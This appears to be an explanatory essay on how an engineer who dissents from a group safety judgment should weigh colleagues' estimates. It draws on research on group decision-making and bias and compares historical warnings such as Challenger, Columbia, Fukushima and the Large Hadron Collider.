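The pooled figure more than triples between the top row and the bottom one under either formula, although nobody has changed their mind. Adding ninety more colleagues who rely on the shared analysis, by contrast, should not change the figure. Whether 2.9% or 10.5% is enough to stop work depends on the threshold for acting, but on many projects the two would lead to different decisions.

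Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence" and borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford almost all accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. The students had plainly picked up the view from their teachers, so agreement among hundreds of them added little to the opinions of a few professors. Engineers who learned the same method from the same textbook are in a similar position. They would all repeat an error in that method even if they had never spoken to each other.

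Independence is a matter of degree, so choosing the right row of the table often means guessing. Agreement among nine people who relied on the same analysis is somewhat stronger evidence than one person's judgment, since any of them might have spotted a mistake. How much stronger depends on whether they checked the analysis or only read its conclusion.

Independent evidence can also count against the dissenter. Suppose two engineers each begin by thinking a failure 5% likely. One runs a test, the other inspects the parts, and each lowers the estimate to 1%. Because their evidence is separate, someone who knew both results should lower the estimate further, to about 0.2%. Either averaging formula would stop at 1%. So when colleagues have gathered separate, reassuring evidence, averaging their estimates gives the dissenter's worry too much weight.

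The engineers who estimated 1% should also adjust. If 2.9% is the right figure for the dissenter, it is right for them too, and it is nearly three times their original estimate. In meetings, people tend to expect the dissenter to resolve a disagreement.

It is also best for everyone to report their original estimate alongside the adjusted one. Suppose the dissenter privately moves to 2.9% and gives the project manager only that figure. If the manager then averages it with nine unchanged estimates of 1%, the result is about 1.2%, which counts the colleagues' opinions twice.

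### What an honest group can miss

Averaging colleagues' opinions can lead to a different conclusion than combining their evidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each knows a different piece of exonerating evidence. Everyone has two reasons to convict and one to acquit, so everyone leans towards guilt, and any formula that combines their opinions will convict. If they had shared all their evidence, they would have found three reasons to acquit and two to convict.

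Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students had to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. The researchers wrote 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad, so A was the best choice for anyone who saw all the facts.

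In some groups, every member saw all the facts. In the others, the researchers divided the facts so that the group as a whole still had all of them, but each member saw only two of A's good points and all four of the bad ones. In some of these groups, every member got a flattering picture of B. In the rest, half the members got a flattering picture of B and half of C, because Stasser and Titus expected that an argument would bring out more information. All the students knew that their fellow members might have facts they lacked. They read the descriptions, privately noted a preference and handed the descriptions back before the discussion.

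Of the 18 groups whose members had seen all the information, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. In the groups with divided information, slightly fewer members preferred A after the discussion than before it. After the discussion, members remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all known at the start. The groups set up to disagree about B and C were no better at discovering A.

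Twenty-five of the groups began with three members privately favouring one candidate and one member favouring another, and the lone member's candidate won in none of them. Seven groups with divided information did choose A, but each started with at least two members who favoured A.

The participants were students with no stake in the outcome, choosing between imaginary politicians. Their question had no checkable answer, whereas an engineer can sometimes settle an argument by pointing to a number. Still, the effect has held up. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that a meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu and colleagues found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided among members than when everyone had all of it. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of the time on what everyone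 already knew.

People in these experiments left facts out without trying to hide them. A fact that four people know has four chances to come up, and people mostly mention facts that support what they already think. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, add that members may have too much to remember, and that what they do remember tends to favour their first choice.

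Sharing all the facts may not be enough for people to reach the right judgment. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested people individually. Each participant got a partial set of facts about job applicants, formed a preference, and then read the record of a discussion in which people had exchanged all the facts. The participants hardly ever found the best applicant, because they judged the new information by the preference they had already formed.

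Sending round a test report is a weak way for a dissenter to share evidence. Colleagues who settled on a 1% risk before seeing the report are likely to treat it as a small exception. Asking them to estimate the risk again from the beginning, with the report among the other documents, gives it a fairer chance. It also helps to discuss the evidence properly with one colleague before the meeting, since having a second person who takes it seriously seems to matter more than improving the presentation.

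### Why people move too little

Groups tend to overlook what only one member knows, but individuals don't listen enough to others. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate the years in which historical events happened, then showed each person somebody else's estimate and let them revise their own. The experimenters rewarded accuracy, so people had a reason to use the advice. Participants moved much less than halfway towards it, even though the adviser was typically no worse at the task.

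Other researchers have repeated the experiment with different kinds of question, and people typically move about 30% of the way toward the other person's estimate. This makes them less accurate than they could be. When two people are equally good at guessing, the average of their guesses is usually closer to the truth than either guess, and its error is never larger than the average error of the two guesses.

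Yaniv and Kleinberger explain the discount by noting that people know the reasons for their own estimate but get only a number from the adviser, so their own estimate seems better supported. An engineer who has spent three weeks on a failure mechanism will feel this strongly. Somebody at 20% who moves 30% of the way towards colleagues at 1% ends up at about 14%, higher than any figure in the table of pooled estimates, even in the row that counts the nine colleagues as one. An engineer whose estimate has barely shifted after hearing from nine colleagues should suspect this bias before crediting their own insight.

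The nine colleagues have the same bias, and less reason to notice it, since each can see eight other people agreeing. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Colleagues may therefore heavily discount a warning from an engineer who raised a false alarm last year, even if the new evidence is better.

The experiments used questions that neither party had studied and that people could answer with a quick guess. Someone who has spent three weeks on a question can reasonably give their own estimate more weight than that of a colleague who has glanced at a summary. Christensen would agree, provided that the reason is the three weeks of work and not the conclusion it led to.

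### When the consensus is close to zero

So far the majority has put the risk at 1%. Engineers often quote much smaller figures, such as one in a million, which need a different kind of correction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is the probability of harm only if the calculation is sound. The theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or someone might have made an arithmetic error.

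Write X for the harm and A for the argument being sound. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Safety analyses usually report only P(X given A), the chance of harm if the analysis is sound. Suppose that figure is 1 in a million, but the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and a serious flaw would raise the chance of harm to 1 in 20. The possibility of a flaw then adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of harm, about fifty times the reported figure. Refining the calculation from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million would hardly change the total. Lowering it would require checking the argument or finding a different argument for the same conclusion.

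In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, and it contributed a great deal. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Agreement among people who shared the assumption about lithium would not have made the prediction more reliable.

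NASA's ground tests of the Orion heat shield failed in a similar way, because everyone relied on tests that used the wrong kind of heating. Kelly's objection about two overconfident colleagues also applies here. Colleagues who agree on a very low estimate often rely on the same argument, and having more people accept that argument does not make it less likely to be wrong.

Under the formula, taking a plain average of the ten opinions is the same as giving each person a one-in-ten chance of being right about the problem. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the colleagues' shared analysis is unsound, and that the dissenter's 20% is right if it is. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, which is also the plain average. If the nine relied on one analysis, an engineer can instead try to estimate how likely that analysis is to be wrong, based on how carefully others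 have checked it.

A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, so P(X given not A) may also be small. Someone who always assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and a 1-in-20 chance of harm if there is one, will judge every bridge in the country to be alarmingly dangerous. The dissenter's argument can also be flawed, and allowing for that will usually lower a 20% estimate towards the risk one would assign to similar systems without any special analysis.

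### Questions to ask before settling on a number

Which row of the table applies depends on facts about the colleagues, most of which are easy to learn by asking. The dissenter should first find out whether the colleagues have seen the dissenter's evidence. If seven of the nine have not read the test report, their 1% estimate leaves out that evidence, and pooling it with the dissenter's 20% is premature. The dissenter should get them to read the report and estimate again. If they still say 1% and can explain how they interpret the report, their opinion deserves its full weight, and the dissenter should expect to lower the 20% a lot.

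Asking each colleague what they looked at and when they made up their mind can show whether they judged separately. "I went through Mark's calculation" and "I trust Mark" are both respectable answers, but a colleague who only trusts Mark adds almost no evidence to his estimate. A colleague who reached the same 1% by another method, without knowing Mark's result, adds a great deal.

The hardest thing to learn is whether some of the nine colleagues privately agree with the dissenter. If three of them would privately estimate 10% instead of 1%, the plain average rises from 2.9% to 5.6%, and the log-odds pooled estimate rises from 1.4% to 2.8%. If all nine independently estimate 1% from their own work after reading the report, the dissenter ought to look for the mistake in the 20% estimate.

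## Warnings that proved right and warnings that did not

An engineer who has settled on an estimate can also compare the warning with earlier ones. Dissenters tend to think of Challenger, while their colleagues may remember a scare that came to nothing. Of the six warnings compared here, three proved right and three did not. It is useful to compare what each dissenter knew at the time and who disagreed.

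### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle had two solid-fuel booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built in segments under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The primary ring was meant to hold back the burning gas, and the secondary ring was a backup. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. Challenger was due to launch the next morning, when the forecast temperature was 26°F to 29°F.

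Thiokol's engineers claimed that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. Roger Boisjoly, an O-ring specialist, compared this to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a teleconference that evening, the engineers recommended that NASA not launch with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight.

Their best evidence came from that 53°F flight a year earlier, when hot gas had got past the primary ring in two joints and left jet-black grease behind it. Boisjoly wrote in *Telecon Meeting* that the memory of inspecting those boosters drove him that day. Another engineer, Arnie Thompson, had squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

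Some evidence also went against Boisjoly's warning. Gas had leaked past a primary ring on a 75°F flight, which made temperature look less important, and four boosters fired on the ground with their rings at around 50°F had not leaked. Boisjoly replied that the deposit from the warm flight was lighter in colour and covered less of the joint. When somebody asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so.

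The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from people on both ends of the call. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that a 53°F limit might hold up launches until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against its advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted thirty minutes.

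About ten engineers joined that discussion. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly went back through his photographs. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, then asked Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. They gave technical reasons, saying that the primary ring could lose three times as much material as on any earlier flight and still seal, and that the secondary ring would work if the primary ring failed to seal. Lund later testified that they had been trying to prove the booster would fail, when normally they had to prove it was ready.

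Boisjoly had warned his management the previous July, in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that he feared losing a flight unless a dedicated team made the joint its first priority. The manager of applied mechanics signed the memo in agreement. On the night of the teleconference, Boisjoly stopped arguing when he saw that nobody was listening. He believed managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide. When NASA's side asked whether anyone on the line disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody answered. After the call, though, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept pressing Mulloy for a delay.

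The officials who gave the final approval to launch Challenger did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. A booster joint leaked, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

Disaster was probably not the most likely outcome of Challenger's launch. Statisticians who later analysed the earlier shuttle flights put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, the launch temperature, and about 2% at 60°F. If the true figure at 31°F was near 13%, most such launches would have returned safely, and people might remember the engineers who opposed this one, if at all, for excessive caution.

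### The argument over the engineers' charts

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in his book *Visual Explanations* that the engineers had the right theory but presented it badly. They sent NASA 13 charts, none of which plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. Tufte drew that chart, and it showed damage rising steeply as the temperature fell. He thought nobody would have dared to launch after seeing it.

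Earlier shuttle flights did have more booster joint problems in cold weather. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, reports problems on all four earlier flights below 63°F, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Anyone who looked only at the damaged flights would have missed this pattern, because seeing it requires comparing them with the many warm flights that had no damage.

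Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, replied that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart because they had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two of the flights. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and much other information in September 1985 but received none of it. Even with the launch temperatures, the engineers would have had to calculate the temperatures of the O-rings, because cold rubber warms up slowly. On the flight with O-rings at 53°F, the air at launch was 64°F.

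Robison and colleagues also objected that Tufte's chart scored overall damage to the rings, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all, and that it mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures. Boisjoly had an obvious interest in this reply, but its main point holds. It is unfair to blame the engineers for failing to plot numbers they had asked for and not been given.

*The Challenger Accident* faults project engineers for neglecting even elementary statistics on the joints in the years before the accident. But Marshall's managers, who had overseen the boosters on all 24 flights, could have looked up the weather at least as easily as the engineers. Even with the chart, Mulloy and Hardy might have kept pointing to the leak at 75°F. But the chart would have answered them better than the comparison of two flights made that night. A dissenter who suspects one variable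 would do well to ask for data on that variable alone, and to tell someone senior if the data doesn't arrive.

Rockwell, which built the orbiter, also gave a warning about the same launch. It worried that ice on the launch tower might break loose and strike the orbiter. Its managers told NASA that they could not assure it was safe to fly, because nobody had launched in such conditions. NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter. Rockwell's vice president of engineering thought serious damage was unlikely but could not rule it out. The commission found that ice did not cause the accident, but still thought the decision to launch was questionable.

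On the morning of the launch, the two warnings looked rather alike. Each came from the company that had built the hardware, concerned conditions outside all previous experience, and described a risk nobody could quantify. Unlike Rockwell's engineers, Thiokol's had damaged hardware from an earlier flight to support their warning.

### Columbia, 2003

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. The next day, engineers reviewing the launch film saw a large piece of insulating foam come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. None of the cameras gave a clear view of the impact, partly because one was out of focus.

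The engineers said that nobody could judge the damage to Columbia's wing without a picture, and asked for one from military telescopes or satellites. They did not claim that the wing was broken. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* records three requests. The most formal came from Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, on behalf of the team assessing the debris. He wrote that without better images the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible".

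The team had some evidence for its concern. Boeing analysts estimated that the foam was up to 20 inches long and had struck at about 500 miles per hour. With these figures, Crater, a program for predicting damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had predicted too much damage in past tests, but the foam was at least 400 times larger than the debris in those tests.

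The engineers had even less evidence about the carbon panels along the wing's front edge. Earlier tests with ice suggested that debris hitting at more than 15 degrees would go through a panel, and one calculated path had the foam hitting at 21 degrees. They reasoned that foam is lighter than ice and that the panel would probably have held. So the people asking for the photographs did not think that the worst had happened.

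Managers turned them down. Linda Ham, who chaired the team running the mission, had told a meeting that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. She and other managers relied on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer they considered an expert on heat protection, who expected only minor damage to tiles. Schomburg was not an expert on the carbon panels, and nobody asked him about the limits of his expertise.

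Rocha sent his request through his engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers took it as something the engineers wanted but did not need. When Ham heard that someone had approached the military, she called several managers to ask whether there was a "requirement" for images. They said they knew of none, and she never asked the debris team. NASA cancelled its request to the military 90 minutes after making it, and the team took this as a final refusal. Rocha had also asked a manager whether the crew could inspect the wing, and got no reply.

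On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a hole the foam had made, and Columbia broke up during re-entry. All seven astronauts died.

Ham's argument that nothing could be done should have been tested separately. Rocha's message listed ways to make re-entry gentler on a damaged wing, and nobody in Ham's chain of command had the clearance to know what military cameras could see. But the debris team also bears some responsibility. The board judged, in findings published by Spaceflight Now, that the information available during the flight was enough to work out what the foam had done, even without good pictures. The team had most of that information and interpreted it too optimistically.

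### Fukushima, 2009

In June 2009 a panel of outside experts was reviewing earthquake safety at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for Japan's regulator. One member, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura, directed a government research centre on active faults and earthquakes. He asked why the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had left out the Jogan earthquake of 869. TEPCO had based its review on a smaller earthquake from 1938. Okamura said the Jogan earthquake had produced a tsunami on a completely different scale.

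He had both written and physical evidence. A chronicle of the period describes the sea flooding the plain around what is now Sendai, north of the plant. Geologists had dug there and found sand from the wave several kilometres inland of the old shoreline, with older layers beneath it that pointed to earlier waves of the same kind. In 2008, researchers had published a model of the earthquake with a magnitude of about 8.4.

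TEPCO's representative answered that the historical damage did not appear to have been that great, and the regulator's officials proposed to deal with the question later. There was some scientific doubt, since nobody knew how far south the fault had broken, and the sand near Sendai was weak evidence of the wave's height at Fukushima. But that was a reason to find out more, and much of the research Okamura cited was by other tsunami specialists. He raised the point again at the panel's next meeting, and the review still went ahead without it.

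TEPCO had information that the panel lacked. In 2008 its engineers had assumed a great earthquake further south along the same ocean trench and calculated a 15.7-metre wave at the plant. The company treated the figure as hypothetical and referred the question to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for study. It gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Four days later, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a wave about 14 metres high over the site, where the reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The water knocked out most of the backup power, and three reactors melted down.

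Okamura was right about the danger, though the earthquake was much larger than the one in the model he relied on. TEPCO's calculations from that model gave a wave of about 9 metres, which would have swamped the seawater pumps near the shore without reaching the reactor buildings. A 9-metre wall would not have stopped the real wave, but watertight rooms and generators on higher ground might have protected the plant, and somebody worried about a 9-metre wave could well have taken those precautions.

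### Shuttle flight STS-121, 2006

In July 2006, three years after the Columbia disaster, NASA's two most senior technical officials, head of safety Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese, voted against launching Discovery on mission STS-121 but were overruled. They worried about the ice-frost ramps, mounds of foam that covered metal brackets on the outside of the fuel tank. A large enough piece could break off and ruin the orbiter's heat shield. They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before the flight.

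Their evidence came from both inspection and modelling. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that engineers had found cracks where thick foam lay on top of other thick foam, a new way for the ramps to fail. The largest piece known to have come off weighed 0.09 pounds, or 0.121 according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Models allowed for pieces of 0.2 pounds, which might do catastrophic damage if they came off at the worst time and place. The piece that hit Columbia weighed 1.67 pounds.

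NASA's engineers formally rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic", meaning they expected a disaster at some point over about 100 flights. The shuttle had never before flown with a risk in that category.

Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections* (2006) reports why NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly. The shuttle had flown more than 100 times with these ramps, and they had caused neither of its two accidents. Griffin argued that the flight record should have been worse if the models were right. This was a fair point, although his head of spaceflight, Bill Gerstenmaier, admitted that nobody could explain why larger pieces had not come off. Changing the ramps was also risky, since the first redesign had done worse than the old design in a wind tunnel.

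The experts were divided in this case. Most people at the two-day review voted to fly, but Gerstenmaier said the engineers had no united position. Bergin reported in *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* that a safety panel at Marshall and a group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable. The Marshall panel expected the ramps to shed foam four times on this flight, rejecting a more reassuring analysis from Lockheed Martin, the tank's manufacturer.

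O'Connor and Scolese signed the certificate for the flight, but each crossed out the words saying that he concurred and wrote in his objection by hand. They declined to appeal. Foam could not stop Discovery from reaching orbit, and the crew could look for damage there, try to repair it, or wait on the space station for another shuttle. The two men thought the risk to the crew was acceptable but the risk of losing the vehicle was not. O'Connor also wanted the administrator to make the decision himself, and voting no ensured that. In a joint statement that NASA (2006) released, they wrote that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

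The rescue plan had a weakness, because the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps. O'Connor acknowledged that launching that shuttle would be a hard decision. Still, his objection had reached Griffin, who had the authority to accept the risk and explained his reasons in public. Griffin said in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* that if NASA stood down whenever anybody objected, it would not need an administrator.

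Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. As with Artemis II, one safe flight is weak evidence that the warning was wrong, particularly because the rating described the danger over 100 flights. The shuttle flew until 2011 without another loss, which is better evidence, although NASA redesigned the ramps during that time. The dissenters may have overstated the danger, or NASA may have flown the old ramps too few times to tell.

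### The Large Hadron Collider, 2008

In 2008, as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, prepared to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, a few critics claimed that its proton collisions might destroy the Earth. Under some theories with extra dimensions of space, the collisions could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such holes to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s. The critics feared that the holes would survive, sink into the Earth and slowly consume it.

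The critics' case rested on the fact that nobody had ever seen a black hole evaporate. They had no anomalous data. The best known were Walter Wagner, who had worked in radiation safety, and Otto Rössler, a German biochemist known for his work on chaos theory. Neither was a particle physicist. Rössler offered his own reading of general relativity, and specialists replied that he had misunderstood it.

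Physicists answered the fear without relying on Hawking's work. In safety reports for CERN in 2003 and 2008, they pointed out that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, many with more energy than the collider can produce. These collisions have in effect repeated the collider's experiment many thousands of times without destroying the Earth.

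That argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this in 2008 by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed stars that astronomers can see and know to be very old.

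Most of the people who wrote the 2008 report worked at CERN, so outsiders had some reason to want a second opinion. But the argument was public, so physicists elsewhere could check each step, and those who did broadly accepted it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the collider as their main example of a reassuring calculation that might itself be mistaken. The argument from dense stars helps with that problem because it would hold even if Hawking were wrong that black holes evaporate.

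Wagner and a co-plaintiff sued in a US federal court in Hawaii to stop the collider, and other critics went to the European Court of Human Rights. Both failed. The collider began physics at high energy in 2010 and has since run at nearly twice that energy without producing any sign of a black hole. Its safe operation refutes the claim that disaster was likely, but it cannot distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from no risk. The argument from the stars matters more for ruling out a risk that small.

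### Iben Browning's earthquake, 1990

Iben Browning, a consultant in New Mexico with a doctorate in biology, gave even odds that a major earthquake would strike the New Madrid fault zone, in the central United States, within a couple of days of 3 December 1990. The Sun and Moon would line up then and pull unusually hard on the Earth, which he thought could set off a fault that was ready to slip. His supporters also said he had predicted the California earthquake of October 1989.

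The danger at New Madrid was real. The area had very large earthquakes in 1811 and 1812, and seismologists had published roughly even odds of a damaging one by 2000. Their estimate covered about 15 years, but Browning put similar odds on a period of a few days.

Seismologists checked Browning's prediction of an earthquake at New Madrid around 3 December. In October, a working group set up to advise the US government reported that the tides around that date would be nothing special. Similar peaks had passed many times without an earthquake there. The group also found that Browning's predictions had done no better than chance, and that he had not really predicted the California earthquake. David Stewart, an earthquake specialist in the region, had supported Browning, which made Browning sound more credible to local officials and reporters.

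Browning gave his forecast in newsletters and talks to business audiences, and newspapers and television spread it. A moderate earthquake in Missouri that September added to the alarm. Schools in several states closed, families bought earthquake insurance and stored water, and reporters crowded into the small town of New Madrid, but the predicted earthquake did not happen.

Some of the supplies were worth having anyway in an earthquake zone. But the region spent money and several months of attention on a date unsupported by evidence. Seismologists did not publish a detailed response until October, after many schools and emergency agencies had made their plans.

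### Managers and fellow experts

Nearly all the Thiokol engineers who had studied the joint agreed with Boisjoly, and the managers overruled them, although people often cite Challenger to encourage someone who stands alone against the experts. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how many of the engineers opposed it. Everyone on Columbia's debris team supported the request for photographs. Okamura cited research that other specialists had published, and the people who put him off worked for the company and the regulator.

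Experts did disagree to some extent about Challenger. Hardy discussed the data with his advisers at Marshall during the break, and they read it as he did. *The Challenger Accident* argues that Marshall's staff sincerely thought the joints were safe, mainly because so many boosters had fired successfully. The positions had been reversed in 1978 and 1979, when two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, called the joint design unacceptable and Thiokol rejected their analysis. But in 1986 the engineers closest to the cold-weather evidence were nearly unanimous.

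These cases are therefore weaker support for defying an expert consensus than they seem. In the two shuttle accidents, the dissenters needed to get the experts' opinion to the person making the decision. By contrast, an engineer whose fellow experts have studied the evidence and rejected the warning is in some ways closer to Wagner or Browning, or in a better case to O'Connor.

### What people could have seen beforehand

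The table leaves out how each story ended, apart from the order of the rows. The first three warnings proved right.

| Warning | Stated mechanism | Anomalous data | Expertise in the field | Support from other experts once asked | Cheap test available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Cold rings seal too slowly | Black grease after the coldest flight | Yes | Nearly all Thiokol's engineers; few at Marshall that night | Yes: plot past flights by temperature, or wait for a warmer day |
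| Columbia | Foam breaches the wing's heat protection | A strike far larger than any in the tests | Yes, though stronger on tiles than on carbon panels | The whole debris team | Yes: take photographs |
| Fukushima | A repeat of the 869 tsunami | Sand far inland | Yes | Other tsunami researchers, with doubts about the wave's size at the plant | Yes: calculate the wave height |
| STS-121 | Cracked foam breaks off and hits the orbiter | Cracks, and small pieces already lost | Yes | Divided | No: wind tunnel tests had not settled it |
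| Collider | Black holes survive and grow | None | No | Almost none | Yes: check against cosmic rays and old stars |
| Browning | Tides trigger the fault | None that survived checking | No | One regional specialist | Yes: compare past tides with past earthquakes |

All six dissenters could describe how the harm would happen, so being able to do that barely helps distinguish good warnings from bad ones. Anomalous data and support from other experts are more useful signs. The three dissenters who proved right had both, while the collider's critics and Browning had little or no evidence of either kind.

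In five of the six cases, a test that needed little effort was available, and the important difference is whether people ran it and shared the result. Physicists and seismologists made comparisons that would have revealed the danger if it existed, and published the results. Nobody took the requested photographs of Columbia. TEPCO had calculated that a tsunami could be taller than the plant's defences, but withheld the result from the panel that was asking about the risk.

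STS-121 is indistinguishable from Columbia in the first three columns of the table, and its dissenters were as well qualified as any listed. But its crew also had a way to survive if the dissenters turned out to be right.

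## How often minority warnings prove right

Three of the six warnings compared above proved right, but that proportion doesn't show how often warnings are right in general. A comparison needs examples of both kinds, so whoever picks them tends to choose similar numbers of each. A dissenter would want to know the base rate, meaning how often warnings of the same kind have proved right in the past. If nineteen in twenty were wrong, the dissenter has a reason to recheck the analysis, whereas if half were right, the colleagues have a reason to recheck theirs. Nobody seems to have published such a figure for minority safety judgments.

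### Why famous cases are a poor sample

After an accident, investigators read old memos to find out who predicted it. Nobody investigates a flight that lands safely, so memos that wrongly predicted an accident stay in the files.

Suppose engineers in some industry raise 1,000 minority warnings, and 50 of them are correct. Colleagues heed 40 of the 50 and fix the problem. The other 10 go unheeded, accidents follow, and the dissenters become well known. Of the 950 mistaken warnings, five cause enough fuss for people outside the industry to remember them. Someone who studies the famous cases finds ten warnings that were right and five that were wrong, and concludes that two in three minority warnings are right, when the true figure is 1 in 20.

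The engineers' colleagues draw a different wrong conclusion from the same 1,000 warnings. They remember that nothing bad happened after 990 of them, including the 40 correct ones that somebody acted on, so warnings seem to them to be right about 1% of the time. The figures are invented, but both mistakes are common, and they may explain why dissenters and managers can disagree so much about how seriously to take a warning.

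Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe a heeded warning that came to look like a false alarm. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, used to cure bacon and ham, react with other substances in the body to form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. Because nitrites also prevent botulism, the US Department of Agriculture did not ban them but told producers in 1978 to use less and to add a form of vitamin C that blocks the reaction. Nearly all bacon was soon free of measurable nitrosamines. Two critics of regulation later listed nitrites among the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

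People on large projects also raise many warnings about different things, and after an accident people remember the one that matched the cause. On the morning Challenger launched, Rockwell was worried about ice and Thiokol's engineers were worried about O-rings. If ice had destroyed the shuttle, engineering students would now study Rockwell's warning instead.

### Knowing how it turned out

Even someone with a complete list of past warnings would have trouble judging them fairly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more likely than it seemed beforehand, once one knows that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people short accounts of obscure events, such as the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the early nineteenth century, and listed four possible endings for each.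 He told one group nothing about the ending and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had happened, so most of those groups heard something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account. People tended to rate an ending as more likely if they had been told it happened.

People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who believed that the British had won gave it about 57%. The second group also thought the facts that pointed towards that outcome were more relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but their estimates were still too high. They were mostly unaware that the information had affected them.

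A reader who knows what happened to Challenger will find it hard to see that the leak on the 75°F flight was a serious objection to the engineers' warning on the evening before the launch.

Outcome bias is the different mistake of judging a decision by its result even when one knows exactly what the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and was expected to add five years to his life, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in some versions of the story and the patient died in others, and students rated the decision.

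The students rated the physician's thinking higher when the patient lived. The researchers found similar results in their other studies, some of which used gambles for money, and the outcome also affected how competent the decision-maker seemed. The students knew they had all the information the physician had, so the patient's death added nothing to what they knew about the choice. When asked, they said the outcome should not count, but it had affected their ratings.

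Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. If a manager overrules a dissenter and the launch goes well, the bias favours the manager at the dissenter's expense. If the launch ends badly, it favours the dissenter, even one who objected for poor reasons.

### The nuclear regulator's record

One way to avoid both biases is to use records made before the outcome was known. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept such records for decades, because its employees can file a differing professional opinion, a formal written objection to a position the agency has already taken. In November 2014 the NRC reported that employees had filed 28 since 2004. The agency had decided 24, one had been withdrawn, and three were still open.

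The agency did not report how many of the 24 changed a decision. It surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and seven of the nine who replied thought the process had added value to the final decision. That is encouraging, although the survey excluded any filers who had left in frustration.

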